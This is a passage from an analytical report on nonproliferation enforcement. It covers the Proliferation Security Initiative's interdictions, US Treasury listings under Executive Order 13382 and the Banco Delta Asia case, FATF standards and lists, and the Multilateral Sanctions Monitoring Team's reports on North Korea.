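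Whoever deserves the credit, the seizure kept those parts from Libya, which makes it a clear case of denial. It is less certain whether the seizure also coerced Libya. Libya renounced its weapons programmes that December, but it had opened secret talks with Britain and the United States in March, before the seizure. The seizure may still have shown Libyan leaders how much the two governments knew.

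### Counting interdictions

American officials have given several totals for the initiative's interdictions. In May 2005 Condoleezza Rice, then secretary of state, credited it with 11. In June 2006 Joseph, then the State Department's senior arms control official, cited "roughly two dozen" occasions in the year to April 2006, and a month later he cited more than 30 shipments. The figures are hard to reconcile. The Congressional Research Service places Rice's 11 within nine months, while Valencia counts them from the initiative's launch two years earlier.

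Valencia's main objection is that outsiders cannot check the totals. Governments keep most operations secret and have published no comparable figure for the years before 2003. Even a real increase might reflect more smuggling or better intelligence rather than better cooperation. He also compared the 30 interdictions with a Stanford database that recorded an average of 65.5 nuclear trafficking incidents a year, and called the result poor. That comparison is weak because the database covers lost and stolen radioactive material, while the initiative mostly targets equipment bound for government programmes.

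The totals also depend on what counts. One American official told a briefing in June 2008 that the initiative succeeded whenever "you stop anything from going to a proliferation destination". By that definition, it can take credit for customs work that officials would have done anyway. The US government described five cases that year, which Boese summarises:

| Date | Cargo or flight | Destination | How governments stopped it |
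|---|---|---|---|
| February 2005 | Coolers usable in a heavy-water reactor programme | Iran | A European government refused an export licence after an American tip |
| November 2006 | Chromium-nickel steel plates, possibly for missiles | Iran | A third country stopped the plates and returned them |
| February 2007 | Eight vibration test systems and eight humidity chambers, made in the United States | Syria | Port authorities seized the equipment and returned it |
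| April 2007 | Sodium perchlorate, an ingredient for solid rocket fuel | Iran | An Asian government sent the shipment back from its port |
| June 2007 | A Syrian plane due to collect suspected missile cargo | North Korea and back | A country refused it permission to fly over |

None of the five cases involved boarding a ship at sea. Four of the transfers already conflicted with a national export law or a Security Council resolution, so, as Boese observes, nobody can know whether governments would have stopped them without the initiative. Governments did stop particular shipments, but some of these denials may have caused only a short delay, as with sodium perchlorate, an ordinary industrial chemical.

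Even a well-documented case can be hard to explain. In 2009 an American destroyer followed the North Korean freighter Kang Nam 1, apparently bound for Myanmar with a banned cargo, until the freighter turned around and went home. The US Navy's chief credited the new Security Council resolution. Valencia reports two other theories: that Malaysia had blocked payment for the cargo at American request, and that North Korea had sent the ship as bait to embarrass Washington.

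Supporters answer that secrecy is necessary because publishing the details of a seizure could reveal how intelligence agencies learned of the shipment. American officials said in 2008 that even they did not know of every operation, because participants kept some from one another. They also argued that the number of interdictions was the wrong measure and pointed instead to participants' growing ability to act, citing eight boarding agreements and 35 exercises involving more than 70 countries. Denmark's ambassador to Washington had gone further in 2005, saying that missile shipments had "fallen significantly" since the initiative began, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) At a Glance*.

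Secrecy is a reasonable excuse for withholding details, but it means outsiders have to take the results on trust. Officials prefer to judge the initiative by its exercises and agreements, but these show only that governments are better prepared, not that Iran or North Korea has received less. Valencia reports that, according to GAO, American agencies had still set no indicators for judging the initiative by November 2008, though Congress had asked for them.

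### Objections and membership

China has objected from the start that interdictions may lack a basis in international law, and it has experienced a mistaken one. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in the Saudi port of Dammam, over Chinese protests, and found none. When the United States and Britain sought a Security Council resolution authorising interdictions in 2004, China threatened a veto. The final text, Resolution 1540, asks states only to "take cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking", according to the Congressional Research Service. Valencia considers the original request an admission that boarding on the high seas needed the Council's backing.

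India and Pakistan have also questioned the initiative's legality, and critics see a double standard in its choice of targets. American officials have said that it is aimed at trade with Iran, North Korea and Syria, but not with India or Pakistan, although both built their nuclear programmes through secret purchasing. Indonesian officials have argued that the initiative conflicts with the law of the sea and with their country's sovereignty over the waters between its islands. South Korea stayed out until 2009 because North Korea had repeatedly warned that joining would mean war.

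Some countries outside the initiative have also stopped or searched suspect shipments. In August 2008, India blocked a North Korean plane from delivering cargo to Iran at American request. A year later, it detained and searched a North Korean ship but found nothing illegal. These cases support Valencia's doubt about how much formal endorsement means, since an endorsing state may also decline to act when asked.

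Membership in the Proliferation Security Initiative has kept growing. Malaysia endorsed its principles in 2014, according to NTI, a nuclear security organisation. In 2024, Tonga became the 115th state to endorse them and the ninth that year, the Pacific Island Times reported. By December 2025 the total was 116. The initiative's *Endorsing States List* (2024) still did not include China, and an earlier version did not include India or Indonesia.

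Recent activity has mainly been exercises and regional meetings. The Proliferation Security Initiative's *PSI Statements and Press Releases* page lists an exercise in France in 2025 and meetings for the Balkan states and for the Nordic and Baltic states. In December 2025, experts from 26 countries met in Tokyo for Pacific Shield 25, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2025). Australian, Japanese, South Korean and American forces practised at sea, and Japanese customs and police practised in port. The participants also discussed smugglers' use of cryptocurrency and the electronic transfer of technology, which ship searches would not detect. New Zealand announced that it would host the 2026 exercise.

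The participants in Tokyo also committed to carrying out the "recently reapplied" UN resolutions on Iran, especially the provisions on seizing and disposing of banned goods. The resolutions give governments that accept the return of the sanctions a legal ground for seizing Iranian cargo in port, where most known ship interdictions have ended. Russia joined the initiative in 2004 but denies that the sanctions are in force, so its ports may treat the same cargo as lawful.

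## Executive Order 13382 and Banco Delta Asia: cutting off procurement networks and their banks

A buyer can route cargo around unfriendly ports, but the seller still wants to be paid, often in dollars. In 2017 dollars made up about 40%, by value, of the payments that banks arranged through the SWIFT messaging network, according to the Belfer Center's *The Long Arm*. Most large dollar payments pass through banks in the United States, where American law applies. In 2005, before the Security Council had imposed any nuclear sanctions on Iran or North Korea, the US government began to use this jurisdiction against weapons procurement. An executive order allowed it to freeze suppliers' property, and a section of an anti-terrorism law allowed it to threaten their banks.

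### Who goes on the list

President George W. Bush signed Executive Order 13382 on 28 June 2005. According to the Arms Control Association's *United States Eyes Proliferators' Assets*, earlier American sanctions had generally barred a supplier from US government contracts, aid and military exports for a fixed period. This had little effect on firms that sought none of these. The new order froze a supplier's property and barred Americans from doing business with it. Its annex named three North Korean organisations, four Iranian and one Syrian, including the Shahid Bakeri Industrial Group, which runs Iran's solid-fuel missile programme.

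*Executive Order 13382* (2005), printed in the Federal Register, gives three grounds for adding names to its list. The State Department may list foreigners whose activities have "materially contributed" to the spread of weapons of mass destruction or missiles that can carry them, or pose a risk of doing so. The Treasury may list anyone who provides, or tries to provide, "financial, material, technological or other support" for such activities or for anyone already on the list. It may also list anyone who acts for a listed person or is owned or controlled by one.

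The second ground, which officials often shorten to "material support", is broader than that phrase suggests. It can cover a bank transfer, freight or a box of connectors. The order sets no minimum amount and does not require the supporter to know what the goods are for. Since supporting a listed person is enough, one listing can lead to another. The U.S. Treasury's May 2026 announcement, *Economic Fury Disrupts Networks Supplying Weapons and UAV Components to Iran*, gives an example. The State Department had listed an Iranian purchasing agency in 2012. The Treasury now listed a Hong Kong company for supporting the agency, and a Dubai company for supporting the Hong Kong company by sending it money, without having to show that the Dubai company had ever handled a weapon.

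Executive Order 13382 does not set a standard of proof. Officials "determine" that someone meets one of its grounds for sanctions after consulting other departments, and they often rely on intelligence and police files. They give no warning before freezing assets, because the owner could move the money in seconds.

A listed firm can petition the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which keeps the list, for removal, arguing that the office has its facts wrong or that the firm has changed. If the petition fails, the firm can sue, but American judges usually defer to the government and may consider classified evidence that the firm never sees. Some firms are removed. The Treasury listed China Great Wall Industry Corporation, which launches satellites, in June 2006 and removed it in 2008, after the company had adopted stricter controls on its exports. The company had a strong reason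 to change because it needed foreign customers.

Once the Treasury lists a firm, Americans who hold its property must block it and report it. The firm still owns the property but cannot use it. The freeze extends to any company in which listed persons together own at least 50%. The Treasury can fine violators even if they did not know they were breaking the rules. The Arms Control Association reported that by June 2006 the government had named 25 entities under the order without disclosing how much money it had frozen. The amount may have been small, since few suppliers to Iran's missile programme would keep money in the United States. The order does more damage by stopping payments that pass through the country.

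### How a dollar payment crosses New York

Suppose a front company in Dubai owes a supplier in Dalian, China, $100,000 for maraging steel. The company's bank and the supplier's bank each have an account at a different bank in New York. Banks use these accounts, called correspondent accounts, to make payments in foreign currencies. On the Dubai bank's instructions, its New York bank subtracts $100,000 from the Dubai bank's balance and passes it to the Dalian bank's New York bank, which adds it to the Dalian bank's balance. The Dalian bank then credits the supplier. Bankers call the steps in New York "clearing".

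The buyer and supplier may never have been to the United States, but two American banks have handled their money. Both banks use software to compare the names on each payment with the Treasury's list. If the supplier's name matches, the bank must freeze the $100,000, but the payment will probably go through if the supplier has a new name that the Treasury has not yet discovered.

Correspondent accounts also give the government power over money that never leaves China. Section 319 of the 2001 Patriot Act lets prosecutors treat a deposit at a foreign bank as if it were in that bank's New York account. If a court allows them to take $100,000 of the supplier's money, they can collect it from the Dalian bank's New York balance, leaving the bank to recover the loss from its customer. *The Long Arm*, published in 2019, counts only four such seizures and explains that prosecutors hesitated partly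 because seizures might damage relations with the bank's home country.

### Karl Lee's companies

Li Fangwei, a businessman in Dalian who called himself Karl Lee, sold Iran graphite, gyroscopes and special metals for about two decades. Arnold and Salisbury write in *Can the U.S. Use Its Long Arm to Stop a Technology Hemorrhage?* (2023) that he began as a middleman supplying the Shahid Bakeri group. The State Department first penalised his company, LIMMT, in 2004, according to King's College London's *Wanted* (2014). The Treasury listed LIMMT under Executive Order 13382 on 13 June 2006.

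The listing stopped several payments to LIMMT, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Designates Iranian Proliferation Network and Identifies New Aliases*, and Lee set up front companies to collect the money instead. LIMMT asked one customer to pay a "new company name and account number", warning that otherwise "the money can be blocked as of last time". It asked another to assure the American authorities that a company called Sino Metallurgy had no connection with LIMMT.

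On 7 April 2009 the Treasury listed Lee himself and eight names that LIMMT had been using, including a version of Sino Metallurgy's name. It also reported that his companies had supplied maraging steel to two Iranian firms, one of which the Security Council had linked to making centrifuge parts. The same day, prosecutors in Manhattan charged Lee with 118 counts of misusing New York banks, according to *Karl Lee's Network Lives On* (Krzyzaniak, 2023).

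Lee then told customers to pay other companies. He was still doing business in New York in 2011, according to the American indictment cited in The Daily Beast's *Tehran’s Chinese Missile Man*. On 29 April 2014 the Treasury listed eight more of his front companies. Two of them had sent Iran at least 23 shipments, according to its *Treasury Targets Networks for Facilitating Iran’s Ballistic Missile Procurement*. Researchers at King's College London searched Chinese company databases and found only four companies behind the eight names, so the number of listings can exaggerate how much of a network the government has found. Prosecutors also used section 319 to seize $6.8 million from Lee, and the State Department offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest.

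Lee's network continued to trade. *Karl Lee, where is he now?* (Liu, 2018) used Chinese court records and trade data to show that Lee, his family and associates were still exporting dual-use goods to Iran. China may have jailed him in 2019, but the evidence is circumstantial. A neighbour in Dalian told documentary makers that he was in prison, and his older brother said he could not reach Lee. In May 2023 American prosecutors unsealed charges against Xiangjiang Qiao, an employee of one of the companies listed in 2014. They accuse him of arranging sales of a dense graphite, suitable for rocket nozzles, to Iran from 2019 to 2022. He allegedly sent two payments of several thousand dollars through American banks to a company that outsiders had not previously connected with Lee.

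Blocked payments are the best evidence that the listings worked, but they do not show that Iran went without the goods, because Lee could ask customers to pay again under another name. Arnold and Salisbury conclude that American enforcement disrupted some of his business and made him much poorer, but that a secret deal between Washington and Beijing probably put him in prison. The enforcement may also have delayed some Iranian purchases, though nobody has published a measure of the delay. Lee could register a company far faster than investigators could trace it. Almost three years passed between the first two Treasury listings, and five more passed before the third.

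### Why banks abandoned Banco Delta Asia

Section 311 of the Patriot Act targets the bank instead of its customer. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) must have "reasonable grounds" for concluding that a foreign bank is "of primary money laundering concern". It must also consider how much of the bank's business is legitimate and consult the State Department and the attorney general. It can then impose any of five "special measures". Four require American banks to keep records or collect information, and the fifth restricts or forbids correspondent accounts for the foreign bank, which can cut it off from dollar clearing.

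On 15 September 2005 the Treasury announced such a finding against Banco Delta Asia, a family-controlled bank in Macau, a Chinese territory with its own financial regulators. FinCEN's *Finding That Banco Delta Asia SARL Is a Financial Institution of Primary...* (2005) describes it as Macau's fourth-smallest commercial bank, with about 340 employees and eight branches, one of them in a casino. In the finding, FinCEN accused the bank of serving North Korean agencies and front companies for more than 20 years, accepting their counterfeit dollars and helping them move large sums in cash, but did not mention nuclear weapons.

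FinCEN only proposed to forbid correspondent accounts, and the ban did not become final until March 2007, but other banks acted sooner. The day after the announcement, Hong Kong's banking regulator wrote to advise every bank it supervised to consider taking action if it had any relationship with Banco Delta Asia, as the HKMA's *Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act* (2005) shows. Many banks in North America, Europe and Asia closed Banco Delta Asia's correspondent accounts. By the time the ban became final, FinCEN knew of no American bank that still held one directly, according to its *Amendment to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations* (2007). The Macau authorities replaced the bank's managers and froze about $25 million in accounts linked to North Korea. Only they could order the freeze, because the money was in Macau, though accounts of the case often credit the US Treasury with it.

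The alarm spread to banks against which Washington had taken no formal action. American officials said in 2006 that banks in several Asian countries had ended or reduced their business with North Korea. Suppose that North Korean customers bring a large bank $1 million a year, and business that depends on dollar clearing brings in $2 billion a year. If keeping those customers creates even a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing access to dollars, the expected annual loss is $2 million, twice what those customers bring in. The bank's managers also could not estimate that chance well, because the Treasury could act on "reasonable grounds" and without warning, so closing the accounts was the safe choice.

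Banco Delta Asia's small size made it a convenient target. The law required FinCEN to consider whether its measures would disrupt international payments, and FinCEN noted that no other banks relied on Banco Delta Asia to clear their payments. Cutting off one of China's largest banks would have been far riskier for American companies and the financial system. The Treasury rarely needed to repeat the punishment. *The Long Arm* counts 11 designations under section 311 from 2001 to 2019. Stuart Levey, the Treasury official in charge, also visited foreign bankers privately with evidence about their Iranian customers. Banks including a German one then began closing accounts.

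### The nuclear test and the money's return

After a round of talks in November 2005, North Korea refused to resume nuclear negotiations with China, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States until it got its money back. It tested missiles in July 2006 and exploded its first nuclear device on 9 October. The financial pressure did not prevent the test and may have influenced its timing, but North Korea had been working towards a bomb for many years before anyone froze its accounts. Five days after the test, the Security Council imposed sanctions.

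North Korea returned to the talks in December, and in February 2007 it agreed to shut its plutonium plant at Yongbyon, while the United States promised to settle the Banco Delta Asia dispute. In March, the United States and Macau agreed that the $25 million could be returned, but the Treasury had just completed the ban on correspondent accounts, so no American bank could handle the transfer without special permission. North Korea wanted a bank transfer because it would show other banks that they could do business with it again. The Bank of China refused to take the money, and diplomats spent weeks looking for a bank that would accept it.

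In June the Federal Reserve Bank of New York finally passed the money to Russia's central bank, which sent it to a Russian commercial bank where North Korea had an account. North Korea shut the Yongbyon reactor in July.

The freeze therefore gave the United States something North Korea wanted enough to bargain over. That is better evidence of coercion than the Lee case, but the agreement also promised fuel oil and other benefits, and North Korea tested another nuclear device in 2009. *The Long Arm* reports that international bankers were troubled to see the United States treat the funds as a money-laundering matter, then release them when North Korea came back to the negotiations.

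FinCEN's ban on Banco Delta Asia remained in place after the bank's customers got relief. The bank's lawyers at Jones Day petitioned FinCEN to cancel the ban, arguing that the main owner did not intend to bring back the managers whom Macau had replaced. FinCEN did not withdraw its finding until August 2020, in the *Withdrawal of the Notice of Finding Involving Banco Delta Asia SARL*, and it reserved the right to investigate the bank again.

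### Does American enforcement discourage other states?

Arnold and Salisbury (2019), in *Going it Alone*, found that American enforcement abroad can disrupt procurement networks but gives other states less reason to adopt the export controls that Resolution 1540 requires. *The Long Arm*, a longer report by the same two researchers, explains how this might happen. Governments usually extradite suspects only for acts that are crimes in both countries. Many American sanctions charges rest on presidential emergency orders, which have few equivalents abroad, so American officials often act without the other government's help. That government may then resent the intrusion and cooperate less. After the United States seized Lee's money in 2014, China's foreign ministry said the action would harm joint work on nonproliferation. Banks may also withdraw from risky countries altogether, and investigators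 then lose the transaction records those banks would have provided.

One reply is that many of these states were not enforcing the rules anyway, and *The Long Arm* itself supplies much of the evidence. Fourteen years after Resolution 1540, more than 50 countries still had no nuclear export control law. The United Arab Emirates and Malaysia, where Khan's network had operated, adopted export laws in 2007 and 2010 only after the United States threatened them with sanctions. American officials first asked China to stop Lee in 2006, years before they seized his money, and China is not known to have acted before 2019. Spector (2016) suggests in *Outlawing State-Sponsored Nuclear-Procurement Programs and Pursuing Recovery of Misappropriated Nuclear Goods* that China may have deliberately ignored exports bound for Iran and North Korea, although China says its economy is too large for it to catch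 every shipment.

Research on why states adopt export controls also somewhat supports this reply. *The Long Arm* cites a study of 30 countries by Stinnett and colleagues, in which a government's administrative capacity helped explain how fully it carried out Resolution 1540, while a strategic partnership with the United States did not. Resentment of Washington may therefore have little effect too. But the study did not test what happens after American prosecutors or the Treasury act against a country's firms, and no one seems to have compared a government's enforcement before and after such an action.

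Arnold and Salisbury's argument is more convincing for governments that already cooperate and could cut back, such as those in Europe, than for governments that had done little to begin with. Threats can produce legislation, as they did in the UAE and Malaysia, although a law passed under pressure may not lead to many prosecutions.

### The order since UN sanctions returned

The United States has used Executive Order 13382 repeatedly since the UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025. The Washington Times (2025) reported that on 12 November 2025 the Treasury listed 32 people and entities under this order and a separate terrorism order. One was Marco Klinge, whom the Treasury accused of helping Iran buy sodium perchlorate, the rocket-fuel ingredient that an Asian port had returned in 2007. In February 2026 the Treasury listed an Iranian company for helping Klinge, and it later acted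 against that company again. Further rounds followed in May, which the Treasury described as its sixth round of nonproliferation listings in support of the restored UN sanctions, and in June, July and September.

Many of the new targets have no direct connection with nuclear weapons. In May the Treasury listed companies that had tried to get shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles for Iran, along with suppliers of drone materials. The Treasury could use an order about weapons of mass destruction because the State Department had already listed the Iranian buyers under that order. Iran's Revolutionary Guards and defence ministry have been on the list since October 2007, so selling them almost anything can count as support.

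Suppliers can still replace a listed company. One of the May targets was Hitex Insulation, a Chinese firm that the Treasury accused of supplying carbon fibre for Iranian drones. By July, the sanctions-data company Kharon had described a sister firm, Hitex Composite, with an address one room away in the same building.

On 29 September 2026 the Treasury listed ten people and companies, including the Iranian defence ministry's representative in Beijing. *US imposes sanctions on 13 tied to Iran weapons procurement* (Shalal, 2026) puts the day's total at 13, including those named by the State Department, and describes the sanctions as part of an effort to make Iran negotiate an end to the war that began in February. Iran has been under heavy military attack and an American naval blockade during that war, so if it does negotiate, it will be hard to tell how much the listings contributed. *Treasury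 Sanctions 10 Targets Over Iran Weapons Procurement Under Operation Economic Outcast* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that one of the ten, the Iranian company Kavoshcom, had supplied electronics to the Shahid Bakeri group. That group had been in the order's original annex 21 years earlier.

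## Financial standards and sanctions monitoring outside the UN

The US Treasury can stop a dollar payment in New York, but a bank in Nairobi or Hanoi checks its customers under its own country's laws. Most of those laws follow standards from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body in Paris that the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. FATF took on terrorist financing in 2001, and in 2012 it added a standard on proliferation financing, meaning money or financial services for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programmes. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a much newer body, tracks North Korea's sanctions violations, as a UN panel did until 2024. Neither body was created by treaty, and neither can punish anyone directly.

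### Forty recommendations and two lists

The FATF has 38 member countries and territories, including China, India and the United States, according to its *Update Re application of UN Security Council Resolutions related to Iran*. The FATF suspended Russia in February 2023. Nine regional bodies apply the FATF's standards to most of the rest of the world.

The standards consist of 40 recommendations for governments, such as making money laundering a crime and requiring banks to identify their customers, find out who really owns a company and report suspicious payments. Officials from other countries review each government, grading both its laws and how well they work. A new round of reviews began in late 2025 and will take nearly six years. Each country now receives a list of changes to make, with deadlines, as the FATF (2026) explained after discussing its reviews of Canada and Türkiye.

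The FATF may put governments that do badly on one of two public lists, which it updates every February, June and October. Countries on the "grey list" have agreed to fix their problems under closer supervision. Prabhu Bank's *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (2026) names the 22 countries on it in February 2026, including Nepal, the bank's own country. After changes in June and October, 18 remained.

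The "black list" contains only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The FATF asks governments to make their banks check all business with these countries more closely. For Iran and North Korea it also asks for "countermeasures", which in its usage are restrictions on financial dealings. (International lawyers use the same word for an otherwise illegal act that answers another state's breach.)

### Why banks follow rules that are not law

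The Financial Action Task Force's recommendations have no legal force until a government writes them into its own law. Even then, grey-listing doesn't prohibit any transactions, but banks still react to it. For example, a large London bank might keep a correspondent account for a small Kenyan bank. Because Kenya is on the grey list, British supervisors will expect the London bank to treat the account as riskier. The bank has to examine more payments and could be fined if it misses an illicit one. If the checks cost $250,000 a year and the account earns $200,000, the bank will probably close it.

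National regulators help by passing the FATF's lists on to banks. On 30 October 2026, the day the FATF last updated the lists, the US Treasury's FinCEN told American banks to consider the FATF's position when reviewing their policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). The political scientist Julia Morse calls this "market enforcement", because banks limiting their own risk end up enforcing the standards on other countries. This gives governments a reason to change their laws before the FATF lists them.

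### Standards that depend on the Council

Recommendation 7 covers the Security Council's sanctions against weapons of mass destruction. Under it, governments should ensure that banks and others freeze, without delay, the assets of anyone the Council has listed under those sanctions, and that nobody provides the listed people or companies with money. A bank can do much of this by comparing its customers' names with the UN list.

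Checking names against the UN list will not catch a front company that is not on it. In October 2020 the FATF therefore broadened Recommendation 1 (Radmore 2020, *FATF updates recommendations*). Banks and other firms must now also assess the risk that someone will breach or evade UN nonproliferation sanctions, or that they will fail to apply those sanctions themselves, and act to reduce that risk. For example, a bank might notice that three unrelated Hong Kong companies are paying for a Chinese trader's metal shipments. Even if no name matches the UN list, the bank should ask who the real buyer is.

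The FATF (2025) reported that only 16% of the countries reviewed were highly or substantially effective at applying the UN's proliferation sanctions. Evaders used intermediaries and cryptocurrency, concealed who owned their companies, and exploited the shipping industry.

Both recommendations apply only to targets the Security Council designates. An American designation under Executive Order 13382 therefore creates no duty under Recommendation 7, however strong the evidence behind it. The Council's remaining asset freezes on Iran expired in October 2023 under the nuclear deal's timetable, and so did the duty to apply them.

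When UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025, the FATF had to decide whether to treat them as valid. On 29 October it announced that all six resolutions applied again "in the same manner" as before the 2015 nuclear deal, that Recommendation 7 covered them, and that reviewers would grade countries on carrying them out. The UN Secretariat takes the same position on the sanctions' validity, but China and Russia reject it. Russia's FATF membership was suspended, but China is a full member, and the FATF normally decides by consensus. China may have let the matter pass because the FATF presented its changes to the text as "minor reference updates".

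FATF reviewers could now lower China's rating if its banks kept accounts that Beijing says it has no duty to freeze, though one low rating would not put China on the grey list. The FATF cannot add names that the Security Council has not listed. With the Council's Iran committee deadlocked, banks are checking their customers against names that were mostly listed more than a decade ago.

### Countermeasures against Iran and North Korea

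The FATF first called for countermeasures against Iran in 2009, because Iran had done too little to prevent terrorist financing. In June 2016, five months after the nuclear deal took effect, Iran committed to an action plan and the FATF suspended the countermeasures. Iran then introduced a system for declaring cash and amended its laws on money laundering and terrorist financing, but much of the plan was unfinished when its deadline passed in January 2018. In October 2019 the FATF asked governments to supervise Iranian banks' foreign branches more closely. It restored the countermeasures in full in February 2020.

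These decisions were formally about financial crime. The passage on Iran in the June 2025 edition of the FATF's *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (2025) did not mention the country's nuclear programme. The October 2025 edition, the first after the UN sanctions returned, reminded governments of their duty to address proliferation financing from Iran. It also named two specific countermeasures, both restricting the opening of bank branches in Iran or by Iranian banks abroad. By June 2026, the FATF had added two more, which were to limit business with people in Iran according to risk and to forbid banks and cryptocurrency firms to open new correspondent accounts for Iranian institutions.

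The pressure has had some effect on Iranian financial law. In 2025 Iran ratified the UN convention against organised crime and then, conditionally, the convention against terrorist financing. Iran International's *Financial Action Task Force (FATF)* (2025) reports that Tehran hoped ratification would improve its access to the world's banks. The FATF kept Iran on the black list because it considered Iran's reservations too broad. Iranian law exempts groups "attempting to end foreign occupation, colonialism and racism" from its definition of terrorist financing, and the FATF wants that exemption removed. Iran's foreign ministry blamed American pressure for the decision to keep Iran on the list, according to TRT World.

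In October 2026 the FATF credited Iran with "limited progress" for creating a way to receive other countries' requests to freeze assets, but again kept it on its blacklist. Rudaw's *Iran to remain on financial blacklist over terrorism financing concerns* describes a split in Tehran, where President Masoud Pezeshkian wants more cooperation and hardliners oppose concessions. The hardliners can argue that Iran would gain little, since American sanctions would still keep most foreign banks away. Iran's legal changes are a small success for coercion, but they concern terrorist financing, and the FATF has never made lifting the countermeasures depend on Iran's nuclear policy.

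The countermeasures can block only trade that passes through banks. Rudaw also cites an October 2026 Reuters investigation, which found that at least $2 billion of military equipment had entered Iran since January 2025. In 97% of the transactions Reuters reviewed, no currency changed hands. Those transactions may not be typical, but they suggest that Iran's military buyers can get much of what they need without using banks.

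North Korea has made no comparable attempt to satisfy the FATF. Since 2011 the FATF has asked governments to close correspondent accounts for North Korean banks, shut those banks' foreign branches and limit business with North Koreans. Yet in February 2024 it noted that the country's connections with the international financial system had increased. North Korea also steals cryptocurrency, which does not require a correspondent account. In February 2025 it stole $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit.

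### What grey-listing costs

The economic effect of grey-listing is hard to measure because the FATF lists countries with weak financial controls, which may deter foreign investors even without a listing. Early studies reviewed in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold 2021) had mixed results. Kudrle compared 38 tax havens from 2000 to 2007 and found that listing had little systematic effect on bank flows. Collin and colleagues used monthly counts of SWIFT payments from 2004 to 2014 and found that listed countries received 7–10% fewer payments from abroad but sent about as many as before.

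Kida and Paetzold studied 89 countries, nearly all emerging or developing, with quarterly data from 2000 to 2017. Capital flows depend on many things besides grey-listing, such as American interest rates and a country's growth, and researchers disagree about which to include. Kida and Paetzold used a statistical method called lasso to select the relevant ones from a long list. They estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP, with direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other lending each falling by around 3% of GDP.

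Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, found a much smaller effect. They estimated the average change over the quarters around a listing, again using an algorithm to choose the control variables, and found that inflows fell by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. When they compared flows just before and just after the FATF published its decision, they found a drop of 1.2–1.4 percentage points. After a country left the list, only 40–70% of the lost inflows came back, perhaps because banks are slow to reopen closed accounts.

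For a country with a quarterly GDP of $25 billion, Lagarda and Verastegui's main estimate implies a loss of $325 million to $650 million, while Kida and Paetzold's implies $1.9 billion. Part of the gap may arise because investors often anticipate a listing during the review, and Lagarda and Verastegui tried to exclude reactions that came before the announcement. Even the smaller estimate is large for a list that restricts no transactions. But neither study measured the effect of the black list, or whether less money reached weapons programmes.

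The costs fall mainly on poorer countries. Lagarda and Verastegui found the drop concentrated in emerging and developing economies. The February 2026 list included Haiti, South Sudan and Yemen, but also Kuwait and Monaco. Most of the listed countries have no known role in any nuclear programme. Lagarda and Verastegui cite Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial reform at real economic cost.

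Charities complain that banks delay their transfers or close their accounts because they work in places the banks consider risky. The FATF tells banks not to cut off whole classes of customers and to let aid and remittances through, according to the Finnish financial regulator's *International cooperation* (Finanssivalvonta, 2026). In June 2026 the FATF also revised Recommendation 6, on terrorism sanctions, to protect humanitarian work, according to The Statesman's *FATF revises terror-funding sanctions rules, brings humanitarian exemptions into focus*. These changes do little to alter banks' incentives, because a regulator may fine a bank for handling a forbidden payment but hardly ever for refusing a lawful one.

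### A replacement for the North Korea panel

Banks and governments need to know which companies, ships and people work for North Korea in order to assess the risk it poses. From 2009, much of that information came from a UN panel of experts, which investigated violations and reported to the Security Council. Russia vetoed the panel's renewal in March 2024. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has since said that reliable information is harder to obtain. It also began its own study of sanctions evasion by Iran, North Korea and Russia, which collected 40 cases, according to the U.S. Treasury.

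Eleven states created the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) that October: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The team monitors and reports on how countries carry out the UN sanctions on North Korea, according to Mr. Sanctions' text of the *Joint Statement on Sanctions Evasion by North Korean Laborers* (2026). Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. Another, in October 2025, covered hacking and North Koreans who do computing work for foreign companies.

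The Security Council required all countries to send North Korean workers home by the end of 2019, but the MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (September 2026) estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 are still working in at least 17 countries, mostly in China and Russia. They earned North Korea $450 million to $800 million in 2025, and the state takes 80–90% of their wages. Russia disguises some as students with student visas, and others build military drones in Russian factories.

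These ranges are wide because the estimates are uncertain, and the figures are hard to reconcile. The average worker in Russia earns about $7,500 a year, and wages in China are usually lower. At $7,500 each, 35,600 workers would earn $267 million, well short of even the lower revenue estimate. Either the true number of workers is much higher or much of the money comes from computing staff, who can earn up to $10,000 a month.

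The team uses information from its member governments and public sources. It says it cannot independently verify everything in the media reports it uses, but has "high confidence" in its conclusions. Before publishing the labour report, it notified 35 countries, invited them to respond, and included replies that contained substantial new information. It also offers favourable publicity to governments that investigate or send workers home.

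The UN panel had advantages that the MSMT cannot reproduce. A Council resolution urged every state to cooperate with the panel, and its eight experts included a Chinese and a Russian, which made its findings harder to dismiss as one-sided. It could also recommend names to the Council's sanctions committee, and every member state must enforce sanctions against those on the UN list. The MSMT consists of the United States and ten friendly governments, and nobody outside the group checks the intelligence they supply. North Korea calls the MSMT a "ghost group", as Hou (2026) reported in *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*.

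But China and Russia cannot delay the new team's reports. In 2018 the United States accused Russia of pressing the UN panel to alter a report that described Russian violations. The new team can openly accuse the Russian government of violations.

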